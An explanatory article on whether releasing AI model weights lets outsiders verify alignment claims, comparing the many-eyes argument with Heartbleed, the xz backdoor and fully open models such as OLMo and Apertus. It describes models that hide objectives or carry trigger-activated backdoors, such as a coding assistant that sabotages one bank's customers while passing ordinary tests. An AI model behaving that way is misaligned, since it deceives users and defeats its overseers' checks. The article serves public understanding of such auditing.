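# Open weights and the many-eyes argument: can public release let society check AI alignment?

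## The many-eyes argument and what open weights make public

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and alter. The best-known AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, stay on their companies' servers, and the public uses them through a website, an app or a programming interface. Supporters of open release cite price, competition and independence from suppliers, among other reasons. They also argue that it helps with safety, because independent researchers can check whether a public model behaves as its developer claims, much as outsiders find faults in software whose source code is public. This is the many-eyes argument, which holds that faults are likely to be found when many independent people can look for them. It comes from the open-source software movement of the 1990s, and in the summer of 2026 it became part of a dispute over whether the United States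 should restrict open models.

### Weights, training and alignment

A language model is a program that predicts which text should come next. Its design takes a modest amount of code, and models of the same design differ almost entirely in their weights, the billions to trillions of numbers that the computer multiplies and adds together with a numerical form of the input to produce a prediction. Developers set the weights through training. They start from random values, feed the model an enormous quantity of text, compare each prediction with the word that actually came next, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many billions of these corrections the model writes fluently, and the developer then trains it further on examples of good conduct and on ratings of its answers. Further training that changes a finished model's behaviour is called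 fine-tuning, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can do it.

Alignment is the fit between the goals a model pursues and the goals people intend it to pursue. An alignment claim is a developer's statement that a model pursues its declared goals, keeps to its declared limits, and has no hidden goals. The absence of hidden goals is the hardest part to check. A model may have a hidden objective, a goal it acquired in training and does not disclose when asked. It may also contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a coding assistant might write sound programs for everyone except customers of one named bank. A tester who did not know the bank's name could run thousands of ordinary tests and see nothing wrong.

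### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private. Outsiders have at most API access, which lets them send inputs to the developer's service and read the outputs but not inspect the model's internals. For example, Meta wants to keep its advanced system Muse Wonder proprietary, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

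Muse Spark Open, from the same company, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (15 October 2026) gives its size as 816 billion weights, also called parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. Reading all the weights at one per second would take a person about 26,000 years.

Developers of open-weight models usually keep the training data and code private. A fully open model, such as Olmo from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, comes with the weights, the training code, and most or all of the data. *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, an essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes restrictions on open models, explains that open weights let people run the model, while the data and code let them build a similar one. Full openness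 is the nearest AI comes to a reproducible build in software, which anyone can repeat and compare bit by bit with the published program. Much of the public debate blurs the distinction between open weights and full openness, because companies often say "open source" when they mean open weights.

Each degree of openness permits different checks. Outsiders with API access alone can use only black-box methods, which rely on the model's inputs and outputs. Those who hold the weights can also use white-box methods, which use the model's internals. They can record the intermediate numbers while the model handles a question, change some and watch the effect, or fine-tune the model and see what behavior emerges. Interpretability research tries to work out from the intermediate numbers what a model is computing. Weight holders also have a fixed copy that the developer cannot quietly replace, and they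 can test it without anyone watching or cutting off the tests.

For now, these advantages mostly apply to models somewhat behind the best. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an October article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the top eight models on one widely used ranking are all closed and that open models trail by a few months. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a British government estimate that open models trail by four to seven months in cyberattack and defence skills. He adds that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8.

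The wish for outside checks is fundamentally political. A government may use a model to sort claims for benefits, or a company may offer hundreds of millions of people an assistant that advises them on money, medicine and news. The people affected cannot see what the system pursues. The institution may be telling the truth when it says the system pursues only their good, but it also has the most to gain from a false assurance. People want evidence of the system's aims that does not depend on the institution's word and that a competent outsider could reproduce without its permission. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, whom Newsroom America cites, sees preventing concentrated power as the clearest argument for open models. A promise of internal oversight does not meet the same need. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, pledged in August 2026 that the company's independent board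 could approve the safety criteria for its releases, as Axios reported in *Zuckerberg* (2026), but this still asked the public to trust another part of Meta.

### Raymond's law

The classic statement of the many-eyes argument comes from the programmer Eric Raymond's essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, first presented at a Linux conference in May 1997 (Raymond, 1997). The essay contrasts software that a small team perfects in private with Linux, the operating system that Linus Torvalds and several thousand part-time volunteers built over the internet. Its eighth rule is "Given a large enough beta-tester and co-developer base ..." Raymond's better-known short version is "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow."

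The longer form is much more demanding because it refers to people already working on the program: beta-testers, who run unfinished versions and report what breaks, and co-developers, who help write the code. Raymond attributes the method's success to contributors selecting themselves, by caring enough about a program to use it, learning how it works, attempting a solution and producing a plausible fix. He describes a core of perhaps one to three developers, surrounded by a halo of helpers that often numbers in the hundreds. Torvalds at times released more than one new version of Linux in a day, partly to keep his volunteers interested. When Raymond tested the method on his own mail program, fetchmail, he put everyone who wrote to him on a mailing list, polled them on design decisions and praised them when they sent corrections. The list had 287 members in November 2000. Publishing the code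 made that community possible, but Raymond's account shows that creating it also took a lot of work.

He also explains why it matters that helpers can read the source code. Users who see a program only from outside report surface symptoms, leave out background and seldom give a reliable way to reproduce the fault. A tester who has read the code can point to a line of code. Torvalds corrected him on one point, saying that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it, and that finding it is the bigger challenge.

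Raymond argues that many testers help because each tries a partly random sample of the ways a program can go wrong, with different tools and habits. For a subtle bug, many people searching at once will do better than a few more skilled people searching in turn. If each of N people has an independent chance p of finding a fault, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at one in a hundred, that chance is about 94 per cent if all 287 of fetchmail's subscribers look, and 3 per cent if only three do. If p is zero because no available method can reveal the fault, the chance stays zero however many people look. The formula also assumes that people search independently, whereas 287 people who all run the same test will succeed or fail together.

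The law is disputed even for software. Raymond reasoned that a system as complex as Linux would have collapsed if the law were false, but this is an inference from one success and cannot account for faults that nobody noticed. Robert Glass, in *Facts and Fallacies of Software Engineering* (2003), called the law a fallacy, arguing that the benefit of extra reviewers drops sharply after the first two to four. In its favour, Idan Amit and Dror Feitelson found in 2020 that Google's most popular public projects had a bug-fix rate 27 per cent higher than its less popular ones. They took this as a sign of better detection, since Google is unlikely to hold its popular projects to a lower standard, but a higher rate of fixes could also mean that heavily used programs change faster and acquire more bugs. Critics of the law usually cite Heartbleed, a serious flaw that remained in widely used public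 code for two years.

### The argument comes to AI

Zuckerberg made the best-known version of the argument for AI in his July 2024 essay "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". Meta had just released the weights, but not the training data, of Llama 3.1, then its largest model. Zuckerberg compared the moment to the rise of Linux over closed versions of Unix, an older operating system. He distinguished intended from unintended harm, and counted most of the catastrophic AI scenarios people worry about as unintended. He argued that open models should be significantly safer against unintended harm because they are more transparent and many people can scrutinise them, and that open-source software had historically been more secure for the same reason.

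Meta has since been less consistent. A year later, Zuckerberg was more guarded, as reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'* (Nolan, 2025). In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark but withheld its weights, citing safety concerns. In August it released a smaller open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and promised an open version of Spark. In an essay published alongside Glimmer, quoted in eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI*, Zuckerberg called it "inherently problematic" to treat an extreme concentration of power as the only safe path. Muse Spark Open followed in October, while Muse Wonder stayed closed. Meta appears to decide model by model, which suggests it doesn't believe that openness always makes models safer.

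The industry made its joint case for open weights on 24 July 2026, in an open letter to American policymakers that Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives in full. The letter came after Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had come close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost, and amid talk in Washington of action against open models and Chinese laboratories. According to NDTV's *The Great AI Rift*, an opinion column by the policy adviser Subimal Bhattacharjee, 25 companies signed at the start, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Palantir. Google and OpenAI stayed out at first but signed that weekend. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the number at 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft counted more than 270 by the next day. The signatories include the Linux Foundation, Mozilla and the non-profit research group EleutherAI,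 but not Anthropic, which makes Claude.

Much of the letter concerns business. The signatories say that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition and give customers control over their own data and tools. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of the weights on release and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. On safety, they write that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", whereas a broad community can examine the behaviour of open models, find vulnerabilities, build safeguards and improve the models over time. They cite open-source software as evidence that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity".

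That passage relies mostly on the comparison, because the signatories name no fault in any model that public examination brought to light. They write about vulnerabilities and behaviour, and the letter never uses the word "alignment". A tester can demonstrate a vulnerability by exploiting it, but a model may show no sign of a hidden aim during testing, so experience with vulnerabilities is only a rough guide to hidden aims. The signatories' interests also matter. Bhattacharjee points out in the NDTV column that Nvidia sells the hardware on which downloaded models run, and that Meta earns its money from advertising and loses little by giving weights away.

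### What Amodei accepts and what he rejects

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered on 27 July in a post published by Anthropic. The company sells access to closed models, and critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, had accused it of using safety to protect its business. Amodei denied ever advocating a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said they provide value to researchers and others.

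He accepts the letter's claims that open weights let more people and firms take part in the AI economy, increase competition for at least some uses, and give customers more say over the systems they rely on. He also agrees with the letter that lawmakers should deal with distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, through targeted legal and commercial rules. He rejects its claims that open weights necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards and that broad access to capable models necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely in both cases. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

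The word "necessarily" limits what Amodei is denying. Axios, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), reported that he rejected the claim that open models necessarily make AI safer, a broader rejection than the one he wrote. In the main text of the post, he neither accepts nor disputes that outsiders can find what is wrong with an open model by examining its behaviour. He proposes getting the same kind of knowledge through mandatory pre-release tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks on every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The public would then rely on the tester's word instead of the developer's. Whether that satisfies someone who distrusts the institution depends on who the tester is and how much of the result the public may see.

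His doubts about the software comparison are older. In an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz for the Big Technology Podcast, released on 30 July 2025 and transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Amodei said that open source does not work in AI as it has elsewhere. People can read the code of open-source software, he said, but "we can't see inside the model", which is why people speak of open weights. He said the benefit of many people adding to a program "doesn't quite work in the same way", and he called open source a red herring. Kantrowitz had asked about competition and whether free models might take Anthropic's customers, so Amodei was not addressing public checks on safety. Fortune (2025) turned the remark into a general claim that language models are too opaque for open-source development to exist at all.

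The objection is strong when applied to public checking. Source code records what a programmer meant the computer to do, in a language made for people to read. Weights are the result of many small corrections, and none of them shows what it is for. Raymond's helpers could point to the faulty line because the source code contained one. Most people who download a model are like his users without source code, who could only describe symptoms.

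But developers cannot read the weights either, so a company that keeps its model closed cannot base an alignment claim on having read them. Weights can also be useful without being readable, because white-box methods let outsiders run experiments that API access rules out. Amodei said in the interview that customers could increasingly do through the cloud many of the things that weights make possible, including fine-tuning, and that Anthropic was looking at ways to let them examine a model's internal activity. That would give outsiders some of the same tools, but the developer would set the terms and could withdraw access.

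### Five steps of scrutiny

Publishing a model protects the public only if five steps of scrutiny follow: access, attention, detection, reporting and repair. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has a four-in-five chance of success once the previous one has succeeded. The chance that all five succeed is then about one in three.

Access requires hardware that can run the model as well as permission to download it. To check a claim about how the developer built the model, a researcher also needs the data and code.

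The short form of Raymond's law leaves out the need for attention. Someone competent has to choose to study this model, and this question about it, over other work. The NDTV column cites an August study in which open models featured in 44 per cent of that year's research papers on a single family of models. That is a lot of use, but most researchers who use a model are not auditing it for hidden aims. The signatories of the July letter seem to recognise this gap, since they ask the government to expand researchers' access to computing power and invest in shared evaluation tools.

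Volunteers can find a fault only with a method capable of revealing it, and p in the arithmetic above is the chance that the method does so. For ordinary bugs and crude misbehaviour, p is plainly greater than zero. For a well-hidden objective, it is unclear whether p is above zero, and if it is zero, adding volunteers does not help.

Reporting means that the finding reaches the people who rely on the model, with enough detail for others to repeat it. Mazin Gilbert, who directs a Linux Foundation body for AI agents, gave the optimistic view in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* that people can fix the vulnerabilities of open models because everyone can see them. That visibility also allows people to attack the models, and a person who finds a flaw may exploit it instead of reporting it.

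Models differ most from software in how they are repaired. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code, and users install the new version. A model has no such line, so the repairer has to retrain it and hope that this removes the fault without breaking anything else. Old copies of open weights also stay in circulation, as both Amodei and the letter's signatories acknowledge, whereas a developer that runs a closed model can replace it for every user at once. But holders of open weights can attempt a repair that the developer refuses to make.

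Each real case tests only some of these steps. Heartbleed was a failure of attention in code that anyone could read. When researchers plant a hidden objective in a model and invite teams to find it, they supply the access and attention themselves, so they mainly test detection. A model too large for most university laboratories to run may fail at the first step, access.

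## Heartbleed and the xz backdoor: two faults in public code

The companies that signed the July letter base much of their safety claim on the record of open-source software. Two well-documented faults in that record are a hard test of Raymond's law. Heartbleed was an honest mistake that stayed for two years in code anyone could read. In xz Utils, a set of data-compression tools, someone deliberately hid a backdoor, and an engineer stumbled on it within five weeks. The xz case is the closer match for a model with a hidden objective, but Heartbleed shows more plainly that a fault can persist in public code when almost nobody inspects it.

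### How Heartbleed worked

OpenSSL is a free library of encryption code that programmers can use instead of writing their own. In 2014, popular web servers such as Apache and Nginx relied on it to run TLS, the protocol that protects traffic between a browser and a website. TLS has an optional feature, the heartbeat, that lets one computer check that the other is still there. The first computer sends a short message, and the other returns it unchanged.

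*The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten et al., 2014) describes the four parts of a heartbeat request: one byte for the type of message, two bytes for the length of the text, the text itself, and at least 16 bytes of random padding. If a browser sends the word "bird" with 16 bytes of padding, the length field holds the number 4 and the request is 1 + 2 + 4 + 16 = 23 bytes long. The server stores the request in memory, reads the length, copies four bytes starting at the letter b, and returns them.

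An attacker sends the same 23 bytes but writes 65,535 in the length field, the largest number that two bytes can hold. Faulty versions of OpenSSL do not compare that number with the size of the message received, so the server copies 65,535 bytes into its reply, starting at the letter b. The first 20 are the word and its padding. The other 65,515 are whatever lies next in the server's memory, which might include another customer's password or the server's private key, the secret it uses to prove its identity. The attacker cannot choose which part of memory comes back but can repeat the request.

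The fix is a single comparison. The server adds 1, 2, the claimed length and 16, and silently drops the request if the total is larger than the number of bytes it received. For the legitimate request, the total is 23, equal to the number of bytes received, so the server answers. For the attack, the total is 65,554 but the server received only 23 bytes, so it drops the request.

### Two years in the open

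Robin Seggelmann, then a doctoral student in Münster, wrote the heartbeat code and submitted it to OpenSSL. Stephen Henson, one of the project's four core developers, reviewed it, missed the error, and added the code to the public repository on 31 December 2011. The project released it in version 1.0.1 on 14 March 2012, with the heartbeat switched on by default, although ordinary websites had no use for it.

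Nobody reported the bug for two years, and then two teams found it independently within a fortnight. Neel Mehta of Google's security staff found it on 21 March 2014. Google repaired its own servers that day and told the OpenSSL developers on 1 April. Engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found it on 2 April and told Finland's national cyber security centre the next day. Once the OpenSSL developers knew that two groups had found the bug, they decided to publish a repair, which came out on 7 April as version 1.0.1g.

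Durumeric and colleagues estimate that 24 to 55 per cent of the secure sites among the million most popular were initially vulnerable, including at least 44 of the top 100. CloudFlare and Akamai, which carry traffic for many large sites, learned of the bug early, while Ubuntu, Cisco and Juniper learned of it at the same time as the attackers. Hostile scans began within 22 hours of public disclosure. On 8 April someone used the bug to take the social insurance numbers of 900 taxpayers from the Canada Revenue Agency in six hours.

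All of the 100 most popular sites were safe within 48 hours. Patching stalled among less popular sites, and almost two months later 3 per cent of the sites using HTTPS in the top million were still vulnerable. Patching did nothing about keys that had already leaked. Only a tenth of the sites still vulnerable after two days replaced their certificates in the following month, and 14 per cent of those kept the old private key, which made the replacement pointless. When the researchers wrote to the operators of the remaining vulnerable servers, patching rose by 47 per cent. All 17 operators who answered a survey already knew about Heartbleed. They usually explained that they had missed some machines or did not directly control them.

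The researchers' scanner had a bug that made it record a server as safe if the test timed out. They estimated the resulting share of false negatives at 6.5 to 10.5 per cent. Anyone who audits an AI model can make the same mistake by counting a test that did not work as one the model passed.

It is uncertain whether anyone exploited Heartbleed before April 2014. Durumeric and colleagues found no sign of it in traffic records from four sites. Bloomberg, citing two unnamed sources, reported that the US National Security Agency had known about the flaw for most of the time it existed and kept it secret for its own use. The agency denied this. If the report was right, someone found the bug early, but the public gained nothing because the finder had a reason not to report it.

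### Who was looking

Accounts of OpenSSL's staff at the time differ slightly. Walden (2020), in *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*, counts no full-time developers. Steve Marquess, who ran the foundation that raised money for OpenSSL, said the project had one and needed half a dozen, according to ITPro's *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed*. That developer was Henson, and the other three members of the core team were volunteers.

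Donations came to about $2,000 a year. Marquess added, in a post quoted in *economics of free software* (2014), that the foundation sold support contracts and consulting, though its gross revenue had never passed $1 million in a year. That paid work tended to go into new features rather than upkeep. The programming magazine ACM Queue calculated that $2,000 would pay for about 20 hours of a good programmer's time to maintain more than half a million lines of code.

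Anyone who checked could have seen the neglect. Nearly 1,500 reported problems stood open in the project's tracker, and the project had no policy for handling security reports. Only 51 people had contributed changes in about sixteen years, partly because the hard-to-read code put newcomers off. The project had also used Coverity, a program that scans code for likely errors. Walden found mentions of it in the developers' notes from 2006 until January 2009, but none after that until May 2014, a month after Heartbleed became public. Regular scans might not have caught Heartbleed, since such tools had trouble with bugs of this kind.

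Raymond said of Heartbleed that "there weren't any eyeballs". That is nearly true, and it fairly defends the law as he first wrote it, which assumed a large base of testers and co-developers. But it means that users can't infer anything from the fact that a program's code is public. They have to find out who has read the code, and how carefully. The journalist Larry Seltzer suspected that openness might even make matters worse, if developers and researchers test public code less thoroughly than closed code.

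### What the rescue money changed

On 24 April 2014 the Linux Foundation announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a fund for open-source projects that the internet depends on. Thirteen companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon, each pledged $100,000 a year for three years. The fund paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and a security audit, and donations paid for two more developers. By December the OpenSSL project had grown from two main developers to fifteen members.

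Contributors made about 60 changes a month to OpenSSL before Heartbleed and about 195 a month in the years after it. The number of contributors rose from 51 to 554, although 331 of them made only one change. Reports of security flaws rose from four a year to thirty a year in the period from 2014 to 2016. Of the 91 flaws reported in those three years, only five were in code written after Heartbleed, and the other 86 were in code that was already public. Walden concludes that a short list of known flaws can mean that nobody is trying to find them. Similarly, a model may have no reported hidden aims because nobody has looked for them.

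Human readers deserve only part of the credit. Sixteen of the reports name the technique that found the flaw, and in all sixteen it was fuzzing, in which a program feeds the software large amounts of malformed input to make it fail. AI tools have since been used to look for old bugs too. The audit that the fund paid for found several potential flaws, but only one of OpenSSL's published vulnerability reports credits the audit team. From July 2014 the project also required a core member to approve every change, and from 2017 it required two approvals. The 2014 rule would not have stopped Heartbleed, because a core member had approved the change that introduced it.

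The fund did not settle who would pay for OpenSSL in the long run. OpenSSL (2023) called the fund's money a "short-term interim measure", and the project has been funded mainly by support contracts since 2020. In August 2023, just over 70 contracts paid for eight people working full-time. This is a more stable arrangement than charity, but it only works for software that companies need help with.

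Other projects were no better off. Techdirt's *The World's Email Encryption Software Relies On One Guy* described how the code behind most popular email encryption programs still depended on one developer in financial trouble, Werner Koch, even after Heartbleed. The fund later gave his project $60,000. In the 2026 essay *Why the security monopoly model doesn't work for AI*, sarahbmyers argues that the companies' money came at moments of crisis and was "never enough", and that open AI models should not depend on the generosity of technology firms or on a few people's free time.

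### What public code made possible

Defenders of open source can fairly reply that public code helped people find the bug and respond to it. Mehta later said that he had been reading OpenSSL line by line, which he could not have done with a competitor's closed code. Because everyone could see the faulty lines, outsiders could explain the bug within hours, write scanners for it and confirm that the repair worked, without having to trust a vendor's account of what had gone wrong.

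Codenomicon's discovery supports the argument less because, unlike the other discovery, it did not depend on access to the source. The company's engineers came across the bug while improving a tool that tests programs from outside, by sending them messages and watching the replies. The tool would have worked on closed software too.

Public code also let critics who distrusted the maintainers start their own version without permission, which customers of a closed product can't do. In the same month, developers of the security-minded operating system OpenBSD copied the whole of OpenSSL and started LibreSSL. They deleted more than 90,000 lines in the first week, and the heartbeat was among the first features they removed. Google made its own copy, BoringSSL, in June. But the LibreSSL team complained that it got no advance notice of the next set of OpenSSL flaws, and some adopters later dropped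 LibreSSL. Alpine Linux returned to OpenSSL in 2019, and Gentoo, another version of Linux, stopped supporting LibreSSL in 2021.

Closed code has old bugs too. In July 2020 Microsoft fixed a serious 17-year-old flaw in the Windows DNS server, which turns website names into network addresses. Researchers at Check Point, a security company, found it without the source code. One bad bug in an open program is therefore weak evidence that open programs are worse. Closed programs may have just as many bugs, and outsiders have more trouble counting them.

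Openness also helps attackers. Open-source developers sometimes publish a security fix in the repository weeks or months before they announce the flaw, and an attacker who watches the repository can work backwards from the fix to find it. About 7 per cent of such fixes fail to remove the flaw completely.

### Does the law hold on average?

Single cases can support either side, so researchers have tried to measure what public scrutiny achieves over time. In 2006 Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* asked whether software becomes more secure with age, like wine, or less secure, like milk. They chose OpenBSD because its developers cared unusually about security and kept a public record of every change. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005, covering fifteen versions, and traced each one through the old code to find when it first appeared.

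Of the 140 flaws, 87 (62 per cent) were already in the first version studied. That is close to the share of the latest code that had not changed since that version, 61 per cent. Half of these old flaws took at least 2.6 years to be found. OpenBSD's developers had carried out an extensive security audit before the study began, so a committed team had already read this code looking for such flaws and had missed at least 87.

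The rate of discovery fell from 58 old flaws in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, and the study's statistical model implies that people had found about two-thirds of the total. This is the study's best evidence for the many-eyes argument, because it suggests that searching leaves fewer bugs to find. But the rate also depends on how many people are searching and how skilled they are, and the study had no data on either. If researchers had lost interest in old code, the reports would have fallen anyway. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. Both programs became more secure with age, though newer developers did not necessarily write safer code.

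None of this shows that openness caused the improvement, because there is little data on closed code to compare with. Eric Rescorla, whose 2004 analysis prompted the OpenBSD study, found no convincing fall in flaw reports for Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, both closed, or for FreeBSD 4.0, which is open. He did find a fall for Red Hat Linux 6.2, which is also open, but noted that other factors could have affected the result. His data did not reliably record when each flaw first appeared, so the analysis is weak evidence either way.

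Nikolay Alexopoulos and colleagues (2022) measured lifetimes on a much larger scale, across thousands of vulnerabilities in widely used open-source projects. Finding the exact day a bug appeared is slow, so they estimated it from the age of the lines each fix changed, a method that is rough for one bug but accurate for the average of many. The average flaw lived for about four years. That figure was about two years in Chromium, the code underneath Google's Chrome browser, and about seven in OpenSSL, so people found Heartbleed early by OpenSSL's standards. According to the conclusions quoted in a mailing-list post by Dana (2024), the study found no evidence that developers are introducing significantly fewer new flaws over time. More hopefully, it also found that flawed code, when fixed, tends to be younger than ordinary code.

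These studies measure time, whereas Raymond's law is about the number of people. In 2009, Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams tested the law on the kernel, the core program, of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4. They compared the change logs, which show who worked on each file, with the list of known vulnerabilities. Files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times more likely to contain a vulnerability than files changed by fewer.

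This result fits poorly with a simple reading of the law, but it does not refute it. Developers who edit a file add code as well as read it, and the busiest files are often the largest, the most complicated and the most attractive to people who hunt for bugs. Meneely and Williams also found more vulnerabilities in files where separate groups had worked without otherwise collaborating, which they took as support for Raymond. The result does count against using the number of contributors as a measure of safety. By that measure, OpenSSL after Heartbleed, with its 331 one-time contributors, would look far safer than it should.

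Glass's objection that extra reviewers add little after the first two to four is partly compatible with Raymond's arithmetic. If each reviewer has an even chance of spotting a bug, the first finds half of the bugs, the second a further quarter, the third an eighth and the fourth a sixteenth, so a fifth reviewer adds little. If each has only one chance in a hundred, the fiftieth reviewer still adds about 60 per cent as much as the first. Glass may be right about ordinary bugs under careful review and Raymond right about obscure ones. But OpenSSL had only one reader, and finding obscure bugs takes dozens of independent and competent readers.

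### The xz backdoor

xz Utils is part of almost every Linux system. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, looked after it in his spare time, and it was not among the projects that received grants from the Core Infrastructure Initiative. From late 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent him small, useful improvements. In 2022 other accounts, probably inventions of the same person or group, complained on the mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. Jia Tan gradually gained the right to change the code and to issue releases. Hamer, Morrison and colleagues (2026), in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07*, a report on a meeting with staff from six US government agencies, describe the same sequence of useful contributions, pressure, years of earned trust and finally the malicious changes.

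The fault had two parts. Jia Tan put the hostile program in the public repository, disguised as sample files that a compression tool needs for its tests. Such files look like meaningless bytes when opened, so nobody had reason to read them. The script that unpacked the program and built it into xz was only in the release files, the packaged copies that Linux distributions download and build from. Release files often contain build scripts that the repository lacks, so the difference raised no alarm.

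Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, released in February and March 2024, contained both parts. On some common Linux systems they interfered with OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote machines. Anyone with a particular secret key could then run commands on the machine without logging in. The program worked as before for everyone else, and a backdoor in a model's weights would also depend on the model behaving normally for everyone without the trigger.

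Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the xz backdoor by accident. He was measuring the database's speed on a test edition of Debian, a Linux distribution, when he noticed that failed logins were using too much processor time. A login that should have taken about 0.3 seconds took about 0.8. He also remembered some odd warnings from a memory-checking tool a few weeks earlier. He traced the delay to the xz library and worked out how the release files differed from the repository. He warned the distributions privately, then published his analysis on 29 March 2024, writing that he was not a security researcher. The distributions quickly went back to older versions of xz. The backdoored versions had mostly reached test editions, which few important servers run.

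Supporters of open source count this as a success, with some justification. Freund could trace a half-second delay to its cause because the code was public, and within days people around the world had analyzed the backdoor and published how it worked. With a closed product, he might have reported the slow logins and waited. But nobody found the backdoor by reading the code. Freund noticed it only because the attacker's program was slow, and a better-written one might have reached the stable editions that most servers run. The open project had also let in the attacker, Jia Tan, who was one of the very few people regularly looking at xz.

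| Step of scrutiny | Heartbleed | xz Utils |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Worked. Anyone could read the faulty lines. | Worked in part. The release files were public, but the script was missing from the repository that reviewers would normally read. |
| Attention | Failed for two years. One core developer reviewed the change. | Failed before release. The attacker was one of two maintainers. |
| Detection | Worked once two skilled teams looked. | Worked by luck, through a side effect. |
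| Reporting | Worked, but some large suppliers heard late. | Worked quickly, first in private and then in public. |
| Repair | Simple patch, slow to reach smaller sites, and many never replaced leaked keys. | Quick return to older versions. |

Both faults got too little attention, and both were easy to repair once someone understood them. They differed in how hard they were to detect, because Seggelmann, unlike the xz attacker, was not trying to fool anyone. Officials at the meeting that Hamer and colleagues describe said that they find it hard to judge the intent behind a change, since an attacker can copy a textbook mistake and pass it off as an accident. One of them said that people may struggle to decode disguised code but are still good at noticing that it is disguised. That clue is missing with weights, because they are unreadable from the start.

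The xz release files could be compared with a public repository. Anyone who had built the program from the repository and compared the result with the official release would have had a reason to ask about the extra script. The Core Infrastructure Initiative had given $250,000 to the Reproducible Builds project, which works to make such comparisons routine, though here the builder would also have had to start from the repository rather than the release files. Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually has only the equivalent of the release files, with nothing to rebuild and compare.

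## OLMo and Apertus: publishing the training data and code as well

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the OLMo models. ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal universities of technology, build the Apertus models with the national supercomputing centre. Both projects release their training data and code along with the weights, so outsiders can compare the weights with the material used to produce them. This makes the models a favourable test of the many-eyes argument, because if outsiders cannot check something about OLMo or Apertus, they cannot check it about a model released as weights alone.

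### What the two projects publish

*OLMo* (2024) describes Ai2's first release, which included the weights, the code, the measurements logged during training, and Dolma, the full training text. Ai2 also published more than 500 checkpoints (copies of the model saved every 1,000 steps) and tools that show which text the model was reading at each step. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) covers a second generation of models, with up to 32 billion weights and thousands of checkpoints. For the third generation, Ai2 released every stage, checkpoint and datapoint that went into the model, which *Olmo 3* (2025) calls the model flow.

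The first Apertus models appeared in September 2025, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The team trained them on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in more than 1,000 languages. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe the October 2026 version, which also accepts images and sound, in *Apertus 1.5*. They used only openly available data and left out websites whose owners had told crawlers to keep away, even where an older crawl had already copied the pages.

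The Apertus team also publishes a charter, a written statement of the principles that should guide the models' behaviour. Nobody can check an alignment claim without a statement of the model's intended goals. The team discloses that only the smaller model went through the last stage of training on the charter, a detail that users of a closed model would be unlikely to learn.

Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year, but weaknesses on key tasks still limit its competitiveness, according to *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (Ibrahim, 2026). Xu and colleagues concede that fully open models generally trail those released only as weights. Most people therefore rely on models that are less well documented.

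### Following an answer back to its training text

Public data helps only if people can search it. The training set of OLMo 2 32B holds 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool on Ai2's public chat site that highlights long passages in the model's answer that appear word for word in that set. The tool takes about four and a half seconds per answer.

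The tool is fast because it sorts the text beforehand. For the phrase "to be or not to be", it lists the phrase from every starting point ("to be or not to be", "be or not to be", "or not to be" and so on) and sorts the list alphabetically. Every passage in the text is then the beginning of some entry, so a search can work like looking up a word in a dictionary, discarding half of the remaining entries at each step. About 42 steps would find a passage among 4.6 trillion entries.

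For each starting point in the model's answer, OLMoTrace finds where the text from that point on would fall in the list. The longest match is with an entry next to that position. The tool drops matches contained in longer ones and keeps the longest and most unusual of the rest, about one for every twenty tokens of the answer. It then fetches up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by relevance to the whole conversation.

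In one example from Liu and colleagues, the model writes that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the user can open the web pages that contain those words. In another, the model solves a competition math problem, but one line of its working also appears in the training data, so it may have partly recalled the solution.

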